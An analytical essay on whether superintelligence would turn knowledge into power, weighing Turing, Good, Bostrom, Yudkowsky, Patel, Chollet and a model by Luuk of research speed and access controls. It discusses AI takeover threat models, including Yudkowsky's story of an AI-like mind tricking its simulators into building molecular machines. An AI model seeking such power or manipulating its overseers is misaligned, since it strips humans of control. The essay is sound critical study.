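# Intelligence, knowledge and power, and what far more capable non-human minds would mean for humans

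## The argument that intelligence brings knowledge and knowledge brings power

One of the oldest arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous holds that a more intelligent mind would learn more about how the world works, that this knowledge would let it do more, and that humans would therefore end up at the mercy of minds far more intelligent than their own. The mathematician Alan Turing drew a conclusion of this kind in 1951, and people who warn about superintelligence still draw it today. Superintelligence means a system that far outperforms the best humans, or large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics mostly accept that such a system would be clever, but they doubt that cleverness can achieve much without money, allies, time and permission.

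Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. A more intelligent mind acquires more knowledge.
2. More knowledge gives a mind more ability to act.
3. A mind with far greater ability to act has power over minds with less.
4. What a mind does with that power depends on its motives.
5. Those motives need not resemble human ones.

If all five hold, humans who live alongside such a mind depend on motives that they may neither share nor be able to change.

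That conclusion does not imply harm, since a mind with this much power might treat humans very well, but humans would no longer be the ones deciding. The premise that conduct depends on motives is close to a truism, and the premise about unfamiliar motives is a weaker relative of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Most of the disagreement is about the step from intelligence to power, which has a logical gap. Premises 1 and 2 are about having *more*, while premise 3 requires *far* more. A mind that knows somewhat more than humans, and can therefore do somewhat more, does not necessarily rule them. Closing the gap requires knowing the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind can achieve with a given increase in intelligence when everything else stays fixed.

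### What the words mean

Intelligence here means how efficiently a mind turns data and existing knowledge into correct conclusions and good plans. Knowledge means true, usable information about how the world is and how it responds to action. Access means the actions an agent is able and allowed to take through a body, tools, money, credentials or authority (some papers call this control). Power over outcomes is the ability to achieve one's aims. Power over others is the ability to get one's way when other agents want something else.

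Intelligence often brings knowledge without bringing much power. An epidemiologist may work out exactly how an outbreak will spread and what would stop it, but without vaccine stocks and a health ministry's backing, she has little power over the outbreak. Even with both, she may have no power over people who refuse the vaccine.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means" to obtain some future good. He distinguished natural power, which consists of faculties of body and mind such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends. He wrote that people gain instrumental power through their natural faculties or through luck, and use it to gain more. In those terms, the dispute about superintelligence is largely about how much instrumental power a mind could gain if it started with superior faculties and little else.

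### From Bacon to Bostrom

The link between knowledge and action goes back to Francis Bacon, the English statesman who wanted to rebuild natural science on experiment. In the *First Book of Aphorisms* of the *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon wrote that "Human knowledge and human power meet in one", because "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced". He argued here only that power requires knowledge, and the neighbouring aphorisms suggest he did not think knowledge was enough, so the slogan "knowledge is power" is a poor guide to his view. Just before, in a passage that an older translation prints under the heading *Aphorisms on the Interpretation of Nature and the Empire of Man*, he wrote that "the unassisted hand, and the understanding left to itself, possess but little power", and that both need instruments. Just after, he wrote that people can produce effects only by putting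 natural bodies together or pulling them apart, and that nature does the rest.

Hobbes, who had worked for Bacon as a young man, put the slogan into its exact Latin form in the 1668 edition of *Leviathan* and immediately qualified it by adding *sed parva*, "but small". He explained that the sciences are small powers because only people who already know a good deal of science can recognise it in someone else. His point concerns power over other people, which experts lack if nobody recognises their expertise.

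In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The "therefore" assumes that greater intelligence would bring control. In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing allowed that humans might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That advantage comes from access to the power supply rather than from intelligence, and in the passage about machines taking control he did not explain how they would overcome it.

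I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, gave a reason to expect a very large difference in intelligence between machines and humans. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

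In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that an intelligence explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Despite the danger, he also held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

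In *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenges how people picture intelligence. He describes life before humans as a long stalemate. Predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and neither side won over hundreds of eons. Then came an animal with soft fingers and no weapons. An observer would have had sound reasons to call it harmless, since cutting stone takes steel, no steel was lying about, and no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. Humans reached steel anyway, by using each tool to make the next, and later learned to manipulate DNA, which fingers are far too big to handle. Yudkowsky thinks people make that observer's mistake when they say that an AI on the internet could do nothing interesting until a human built it a robot body.

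Yudkowsky is equally dismissive of two common sayings. When people tell him that success takes more than intelligence, he replies that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". This reply relies on defining intelligence as whatever the brain does. When they say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that guns didn't grow on trees. Here he is making a causal claim that minds created weapons and money, so a capable enough mind that lacks them can make its own. That may well be right, but it took our whole species a very long time to develop guns, and Yudkowsky's essay gives no argument that one mind could do the same quickly or against opposition.

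The best-known analogy for the argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom argues that human fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Fitch put to him in an interview (*Letter from Utopia*). The gorilla comparison covers only part of his case. An argument map of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology shows three supports for the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably take over the Earth's resources: its "superpower", the orthogonality thesis, and instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different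 final goals would want many of the same means. Someone could therefore accept that a superintelligence would have great power but reject the takeover conclusion by disputing Bostrom's claims about goals.

### When the definition does the work

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), a short essay challenging the link between the two. He recounts being asked what intelligence is and giving a stock answer, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that the most intelligent man alive must then be Donald Trump, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had defined intelligence as power, under which definition nobody in history has been more intelligent than Stalin.

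If "intelligent" means "able to reach its goals", the claim that a more intelligent mind has more power over outcomes becomes the claim that a mind more able to reach its goals is more able to reach its goals. Knowledge no longer plays any part in the argument, and no observation could count against it, since whoever wins a contest is by definition the more intelligent party. This tautology is harmless until somebody sees an AI system beat humans at mathematics and programming, calls it more intelligent on that basis, and concludes that it will get its way. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the tests measured problem-solving, not success at reaching goals against opposition.

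Patel then tries a narrower definition of intelligence, roughly skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. Under this definition, the link between intelligence and power is an empirical claim, and he thinks the link is weak. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he guesses, without data, that extreme power may correlate less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate and that government gives him authority. Patel blames games like Go and Diplomacy for the contrary intuition, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but denies that training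 systems to be very good at economically valuable tasks such as coding does much to produce them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish an AI system's capability from its power.

The Stalin example is a little unfair to the definition that Patel started from. That definition includes the phrase "across a wide range of domains", and Stalin would presumably have achieved much less in a physics laboratory, or in a village with no party behind him. The natural fix is to account for the resources an agent had. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do this by defining intelligence as optimisation power (roughly, the ability to steer events towards a goal) divided by the resources used. This greatly lowers Stalin's score, because he had the Soviet state at his disposal.

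*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point through chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can start a game without one of his rooks and probably still beat an ordinary player. The wider the skill gap, the more pieces he must give up to make the game roughly even.

This revision is better but still partly circular, because with equal resources the more intelligent party does better by definition. It leaves open how large a disadvantage in resources a given advantage in intelligence can make up for. Chess players can measure that disadvantage in pieces, but nobody has a comparable scale for states, firms or laboratories. Defining intelligence as efficiency in reaching correct conclusions and good plans leaves open the whole question of whether intelligence brings power, because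 even a brilliant plan may never be carried out.

The main reply in the comments on Patel's essay is that his facts are right but don't support his conclusion. The most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but this shows only that other traits matter too, such as charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk. Intelligence may still contribute strongly to power. Trump might achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, for example, and someone with an IQ of 70 might be unable to become president.

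Even if intelligence mattered as much to power as any other trait, we should not expect physicists to run the world. Suppose power were the sum of four independent, normally distributed traits with equal weight, one of them intelligence. Each trait would then correlate with power at 0.5. A person at the one-in-a-million level of power, about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is roughly the top one percent, and some 70 million people alive today would be more intelligent.

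The reply is correct, but its two questions don't establish the argument's conclusion. If nobody with an IQ of 70 becomes president, that would show that becoming president requires some minimum intelligence, but intelligence above that minimum might still bring no gain. The question about ten extra points does address whether more intelligence brings more power, but it has no obvious answer. Neither question concerns minds well outside the human range.

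The same commenter agrees with Patel that we should picture collectives of AI systems outcompeting everyone else, but is not reassured by this. An AI can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so a single system is already a group, with far fewer barriers to communication within it than between AI and humans. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that one system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, in thousands of cooperating instances. Both comments are replies to the point about trust, because a mind that can staff its own projects needs less cooperation from strangers. They do less to answer the point about authority, because copies do not come with legal powers or land, and they still need someone's permission to use the power station.

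### Three readings of "in proportion"

If the link between intelligence and power is a matter of fact, its strength is still in question. People often say that power grows "in proportion" to intelligence, but this can mean claims of very different strength. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and identified what he considered its most crucial assumption. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He wrote that it might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. His thesis is about designing machines, but each of those doubts has a counterpart for power.

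On the weakest reading, more intelligence always gives some more power if access and everything else stay fixed. This is easy to believe, but it doesn't establish how much more power. Suppose power is *I*/(1 + *I*), where *I* is intelligence and a power of 1 is complete control over some outcome. Power then rises with every increase in intelligence. It is 0.90 at *I* = 9 and 0.99 at *I* = 99, so an elevenfold increase in intelligence adds only 0.09, and no further increase can add more than 0.01. Someone who believed this formula could accept that more intelligent minds are always more powerful and still see no reason to fear a mind vastly more intelligent than humans.

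On a stronger reading, equal steps in intelligence give equal gains in power. The argument's conclusion would then follow if the difference in intelligence were large, but whether this reading holds depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Similarly, if each doubling of intelligence adds a fixed amount of power, returns diminish on the original scale but are constant on a scale that counts doublings. "Equal steps" therefore means nothing until someone defines the unit of intelligence independently of the power it is supposed to explain, for instance by test scores or by the length of task a system can finish.

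Once the unit is fixed, returns can diminish sharply. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these increases compound forever, the total gain is only about 21%.

Chalmers also suggests that one can do without a single scale of intelligence by asking whether particular capacities rise together. For example, one can ask whether a system that gets better at programming also gets better at science, or at taking over the world, which he lists among the capacities people care about. He considers each such correlation a substantive question, and warns that correlations found among humans may not hold for artificial systems.

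The remaining possibility is that gains from intelligence are small up to some threshold and large beyond it. Yudkowsky's story of the soft-fingered animal fits this reading best. For most of the history of life, a somewhat better brain was about as useful as a thicker shell, and then one lineage became able to make tools that made tools. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes something similar in chess. A moderately better opponent usually wins but sometimes makes a blunder that you correctly recognize. If the difference in skill is large enough, you can no longer find any of your opponent's mistakes, and when a move looks bad, you doubt your own analysis instead.

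The argument then depends on where the thresholds are. Humans crossed one, but that does not mean there is another above human intelligence. A species that can accumulate science may already have made the big jump, and a more intelligent mind might just do the same things faster. If there is a second threshold, weak AI systems are a poor guide to strong ones. People who believe in a second threshold and people who think intelligence never brings much power should both expect a period in which AI systems become much more intelligent but only slightly more powerful.

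## How much knowledge intelligence can produce

Critics of the argument rarely dispute its first premise, that a more intelligent mind acquires more knowledge. If intelligence is efficiency in turning data into correct conclusions, this is close to true by definition. How much more knowledge such a mind acquires depends on how much it can work out from the data it already has and how much requires new data.

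A mind learns from data by weighing hypotheses against each other. The standard account of how to do this is Bayes' rule. The mind gives each hypothesis a starting weight, multiplies it by how probable the observed data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, and a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with the first and 30% of patients with the second. After a positive result, the weights are 75% and 25%. The weights of hypotheses that keep predicting badly shrink towards zero.

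A mind can also choose what to observe next, and choosing well can greatly reduce the number of observations it needs. Suppose that one of 1,024 equally plausible hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but someone who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses needs only ten. With a million hypotheses, the figures are about 500,000 and 20. Intelligence can therefore replace a lot of data, but not all of it, because a yes-or-no test can rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses on average. Neither method works if nobody has thought of the true hypothesis.

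### The alien message

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that data contain far more than humans extract from them. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, timed so that the pattern is visible only from Earth. People soon notice that the resulting string of bits nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits and falls into groups of 32. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having delivered about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte.

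People then have ten years to think before the next batch. Two theories survive. The message is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second batch favour the first theory. The third batch contains information about accelerations, and people have to make major revisions to the physics they had guessed. By the fifth batch, they know almost exactly what to expect.

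Much later, humanity, which plays the AI in this story, concludes that the senders are rather dim creatures who run our universe as a simulation and whose time passes far more slowly than ours. Humanity talks the senders into giving it internet access, designs molecular machines for their world, and tricks someone there into mixing the ingredients. All of this takes three days by the senders' clock.

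Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence applying Bayes' rule to a webcam feed would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. But he objects that when people hear that learning from data has a bound, they assume the bound must be near what humans achieve.

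That complaint is fair, but listing general relativity as a hypothesis is very different from knowing that it is true. Near the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion, so over a fall of half a metre the two theories disagree by less than a nanometre. One pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. Thinking harder about three such frames would not show which theory was right. To find out, astronomers needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending during an eclipse.

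The story is also more moderate than its moral. After millennia of frames, the humans still do not fully know the senders' physics. They learn much more once they can read the senders' physics papers. Being more intelligent, they get "far more from their experiments than they had", but the senders still had to do the experiments. The story's boldest assumption is that molecules the humans later design by calculation work at the first attempt. It offers no argument that this is possible, and much of the dispute about superintelligence and physical technology is over whether it is.

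Existing machines have not settled how much knowledge intelligence can produce. Commenters in a LessWrong thread on *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discussed a program whose makers had programmed it to look for conservation laws, in a situation they had picked because doing so was useful there. One commenter pointed out that most of the mental work is done by the time you are considering the right hypothesis. Another, evidently Yudkowsky himself, called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it was no evidence for his claim.

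### The ceiling for an ideal learner

Yudkowsky compares humans with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives a program of length *L* bits a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight, and then applies Bayes' rule.

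Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong this learner can be. In the simplest case, some program generates the data exactly, and the shortest such program is *K* bits long. That program alone contributes 2^(−*K*) to the probability the learner gives the whole data stream, so this probability can never fall below 2^(−*K*). Each time the learner gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the stream so far at least halves. That can happen at most *K* times, however long the stream is. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 such mistakes.

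When the data are partly random, no learner can predict every bit, so the bound applies to avoidable error. At each step, this error is the squared difference between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Its expected total over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

This bound partly supports Yudkowsky. If a simple process generates the data, an ideal learner needs very little of it to make nearly perfect predictions, and the known laws of physics are short. But a program that generates a webcam feed must also specify where the grass is, how an apple is built and what the lens does to the light. The learner must get all of that from data too, and nobody knows how long the program would be.

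Solomonoff's bound does not help a learner choose between two programs that have made identical predictions so far. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same numbers, so their ratio stays where it started. Suppose two theories of a drug agree about every patient treated so far, all of them adults, but disagree about children. An ideal learner will favour the shorter theory, which may be wrong. Solomonoff's result permits this because it limits the total error but not when it occurs. The error may well come when the learner first tries something new, which is when an agent that wants to change the world most needs to be right.

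The ideal learner also cannot run on any computer, because it would have to determine what every possible program eventually outputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, nevertheless treat "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. Their co-author Marcus Hutter developed that theory, which joins Solomonoff's learner to a rule for choosing actions. This endpoint shows that the upper limit is high, but not how close a buildable machine could come to it.

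### Whether humans are already close to it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks humans are fairly close to the upper limit of intelligence. He argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, which drew a long rebuttal, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced a set of visual puzzles called ARC and a definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. In a 2026 post he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since polishing a nearly round ball achieves little. He allowed that smart people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have faster processing and better memory,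 but he thought people could get most of those benefits from external tools.

Treating intelligence as a ratio implies an upper bound, because no learner can extract more than the data contain. Whether humans are near that bound is an empirical question, and nobody has measured the distance. One piece of evidence that they are is that people score about 85% on ARC after seeing very few examples, while AI systems with much more data used to score far lower. OpenAI's o3 model closed that gap in December 2024, scoring 87.5% on the first version of the test with a very large amount of computing power. This does not refute Chollet, because o3 learned from vastly more text than any person reads. But the old gap was already weak evidence, since it showed only that humans learned more efficiently than the machines of the time, which could be true even if both were very far from the best possible.

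In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post replying to Chollet, Towell accepts that humans are close to optimal at the kinds of problems our ancestors faced but denies that this carries over to other kinds. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the rest across all possible problems. The theorem is not enough to support his claim, because it averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, and the actual world has a great deal of pattern.

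Towell's point about working memory is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still think about only roughly seven at a time, and so may miss a pattern that involves all 500 at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The shape depends on thousands of interactions together, and decades of human work with supercomputers had not solved the problem. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people built. That would be consistent with his claim about humans, but he would also be conceding that there was a lot left to extract from the data. AlphaFold is a poor example of doing without experiments, because it had to train on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

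A related defence of human minds is that they are universal. DragonGod, in *why do people think humans are stupid*, argues that a motivated person with enough time, paper and computers could understand anything, so a superintelligence would be faster but not different in kind. A commenter asks whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what score it becomes true. If there is no sharp boundary among people, it is hard to see why the most intelligent of them should mark the end of the scale. Even if the only difference were speed, humans would, for most practical purposes, lack any discovery that would take them a thousand years to make.

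Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, how much a mind learns also depends on how much data it takes in. A mind with human efficiency that reads a million times as much as a person, and remembers it, would know far more than any person. Chollet's bound would rule out only a mind that needs hardly any data.

### Research as a search

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quantifies how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, compares two systems that start with the same knowledge and computing budget. Each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, and the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass testing more often. Information that a system already has permission to read counts as existing knowledge, while hacking into a database counts as gaining access,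 which Luuk calls control.

In his model an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis from a pool and tests it. A share *r* of the pool is productive, meaning that the test will succeed and bring progress. With probability *b*, the agent's skill, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. For two agents with skills *b1* and *b2*, the first is faster by a factor of

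*M* = (*b1* + (1 − *b1*)*r*) / (*b2* + (1 − *b2*)*r*)

If a superintelligent agent has a skill of 0.9 and an ordinary one has 0.1, the speed-up *M* depends on *r*, the share of hypotheses that are productive. At *r* = 0.5, *M* is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because even random picks do well. *M* rises to about 4.8 at *r* = 0.1 and about 8.3 at *r* = 0.01. As *r* approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed, and *M* approaches the ratio of the two skills, 0.9/0.1 = 9, which it cannot exceed however hard the problem is.

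Luuk then ran a simulation in which discoveries depend on each other. It contains 100 real hypotheses, mixed with useless ones. An agent can test some of the real hypotheses only after confirming others, and the value of each depends on which others the agent has already adopted. In four of the six scenarios, the agent starts with 10% of the knowledge and nine useless hypotheses for every real one. In the other two, it starts with 70%. A test takes one unit of time in digital settings and 100 in physical ones, whatever the agent's intelligence. Two scenarios add ten gates, which represent required authorisations and make particular tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran agents of five skill levels 100 times in each scenario and measured how long each took to make every discovery open to it.

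| Scenario | Ordinary agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, 10% known, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, 10% known, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

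All the speed-ups are less than ninefold. With about 5% of hypotheses productive at the start, the formula alone gives a speed-up of 6.2 for the digital and physical cases without gates. The simulated figures are higher, probably because the last few productive hypotheses are rarer and harder to find by luck. An agent that picks almost entirely at random is up to 82 times slower than the superintelligent one, but raising an agent's skill from 0.9 to perfect makes it only 2% to 12% faster.

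Luuk uses the first two rows to pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to overtake the world within days. If the remaining work is easy, a superintelligence is fast, but so is everyone else. If the work is hard, its advantage is large, but mainly because others waste more time, and in physical domains each test is slow for everyone. He grants that the dilemma doesn't apply to digital domains, where there can be many bad hypotheses but tests are very quick. For example, an AI system looking for software flaws can try thousands of ideas in the time a biologist needs to grow one culture.

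The formula and simulation belong to a wider scheme in which an agent's impact is *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I*, *K* and *C* are intelligence, knowledge and access, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Intelligence has no effect without the other two, knowledge has no effect without access, and access has some effect alone, as when an autocrat of ordinary ability does enormous damage. Luuk concludes that governments and developers should restrict what AI systems can do and read before they try to limit intelligence. The form of the expression already favours that conclusion, because with full knowledge and access, going from no intelligence to superintelligence raises the total only from 2 to 3. Luuk describes the expression as an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, so one should not read this ratio as a finding. The harder question is how quickly intelligence can increase knowledge and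 access, and his simulation addresses this mainly for knowledge.

### Archimedes and the missing centuries

Luuk makes an informal argument for the same view using Archimedes, who estimated π closely, found the law of the lever and nearly invented integral calculus. Archimedes was presumably as intelligent as Einstein, yet he did not produce the theory of relativity, the normal distribution or a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Luuk argues that he lacked the knowledge such results build on. If relativity were step 1,000 of a staircase, Archimedes would have been at about step 150, too far away to reach it in one lifetime, however brilliant he was. A superintelligence today would likewise lack the knowledge needed for discoveries that lie several centuries ahead.

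Archimedes had no systematic planetary observations and no measurements of the speed of light, and he could not have produced them by thinking. He also lacked algebraic notation and calculus, which are products of thought. Two of the three achievements that Luuk says were out of his reach, the normal distribution and Fermat's Last Theorem, are pure mathematics. Archimedes could not reach them because one man can do only so much reasoning before he dies. A machine that reasons much faster, does not die and can copy itself might get through those steps quickly, so Luuk's argument is strong only for the steps that need observations.

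### Weak points in the model

The most important number in the model is the ordinary agent's skill, which Luuk does not base on any measurement. Because skill is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1. If human scientists had a skill of 0.001 on some hard problem, and only one hypothesis in a million were productive, the formula would make the superintelligent agent about 900 times as fast. Such a large pool of hypotheses is plausible, since Luuk himself cites an estimate of 10^33 drug-like molecules. The bound is correct, but without a measurement of human skill it does not show that returns to intelligence are small.

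A fixed probability also leaves out much of what good researchers do. They learn from a failed test which other ideas to drop, find principles that cover many cases, and think of hypotheses that were not in the pool. Luuk acknowledges that he omits transfer between hypotheses, abstraction and planning ahead, but replies that there is little left to gain because perfect skill hardly beats 0.9. That result depends on a scale that stops at 1 and a pool that is the same for everyone. Agents at every level in the simulation end up with about the same discoveries and differ only in how long they take, so it cannot represent a mind that makes discoveries others never would.

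Luuk says the model's strongest assumption is that each test has a fixed cost. A clever agent might invent a better instrument, or a single experiment that tests many hypotheses at once. He answers that new methods have to be tested too, which is true, but inventors do that testing once and benefit in every later experiment. The first human genome took more than a decade to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day. That improvement took many years and a lot of engineering, so it is evidence for Luuk's assumption over weeks but against it over decades. He accepts that his simulation does not capture this kind of improvement.

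In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) reaches a related result for AI systems that design their successors. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the gains per round. It can still grow very fast, because a minimum time per round does not limit the gain from each round. Similarly, a minimum time per experiment does not limit how much each one can reveal. Luuk's agents confirm one thing per test, but a well-chosen experiment guided by a powerful theory can settle many questions.

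How much the remaining delay matters depends on which outcome one fears. In the physical scenario without gates, the superintelligent agent needs the time of about ten tests and the ordinary agent about 88. If a test takes a month, the superintelligent agent needs ten months and the ordinary agent more than seven years. Ten months is far too slow for a takeover within days, but a lead of six years over every rival could be decisive, and Luuk says that his model does not represent races between competitors. The effect of his gates is similarly ambiguous. In the digital setting, they multiply the superintelligent agent's time by almost five and the ordinary agent's by 1.6, but the superintelligent agent still finishes in about a third of the ordinary agent's time.

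Finally, Luuk assumes that reasoning alone produces no knowledge about the physical world. This is partly a matter of definition, because he counts a proposition as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. He points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. But an agent can act on a well-founded conclusion without waiting for confirmation. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one, because the physicists trusted their calculations. They did test the more complicated plutonium design first, and the calculations for both designs relied on years of laboratory measurements. A better mind could presumably skip more tests. How many more would depend on how well existing measurements determine the result and, in chaotic systems such as the weather, on how quickly small errors grow.

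### Mathematics and biology

Mathematics is the field where reasoning is enough, as Luuk agrees. Mathematicians work from axioms and earlier theorems, which are fully available to anyone, and they can check a proof without a laboratory. If intelligence can turn existing knowledge into new knowledge on a large scale, it should do so first in mathematics, and it has. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI has used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. They give this as an example of what very expensive AI runs can now do, along with a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

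Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. This makes errors in the reasoning very unlikely, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Without a formal proof, an error can go unnoticed until a mathematician reads the manuscript closely. The number of manuscripts doesn't show how many of the results are correct or important, but it is far more than most mathematicians write in a lifetime. As Luuk notes, a theorem gives nobody any physical power until someone builds something with it.

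Biology is different because its facts are largely accidents of history. The laws of physics permit an enormous number of enzymes, and evolution produced only some of them. Nobody could deduce which ones from the laws, so people have to find out by observation.

If a laboratory shares unpublished measurements with an AI system and the system then identifies a new enzyme, it is hard to tell how much of the discovery came from the system's reasoning and how much from the laboratory's. Proofs don't raise this difficulty, because a reader can check a proof without knowing where the idea came from. For the argument about power, the source of the evidence matters more than who deserves credit. An AI system that combines other people's measurements into a correct conclusion has produced knowledge, and published biology probably contains many such conclusions that nobody has drawn. Their number limits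 what intelligence can achieve in biology without new laboratory work, and no one has a good estimate of it.

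## How much control a given amount of knowledge gives

Bacon wrote that human knowledge and human power meet in one, but he did not say how much power a given amount of knowledge brings. Exact answers exist for two situations, repeated betting and the control of an uncertain system. In both, the benefit of knowing more is at most proportional to the amount of relevant information, if the benefit is measured in the right way. This relationship fails outside those situations, sometimes badly.

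### Bits and mutual information

Both results measure information in bits, the unit used in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Bits also measure uncertainty, or entropy. If the possible states of something have probabilities *p*, its entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over those states. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before you see the result, the toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none.

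*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. Suppose a friend tells you how a fair coin landed and is right 75% of the time. Your uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the report carries 0.19 bits about the coin. A friend who is right half the time gives you no information, while one who is always wrong gives you a full bit, because you can reverse the answer. A book on an unrelated subject has no mutual information with the coin, however much information it contains.

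### The gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while he can still bet on them at even money. If the results are always correct, he bets everything and doubles his money each time. If some results are wrong, betting everything still maximises his average winnings, but he loses all his money the first time he bets on a wrong result.

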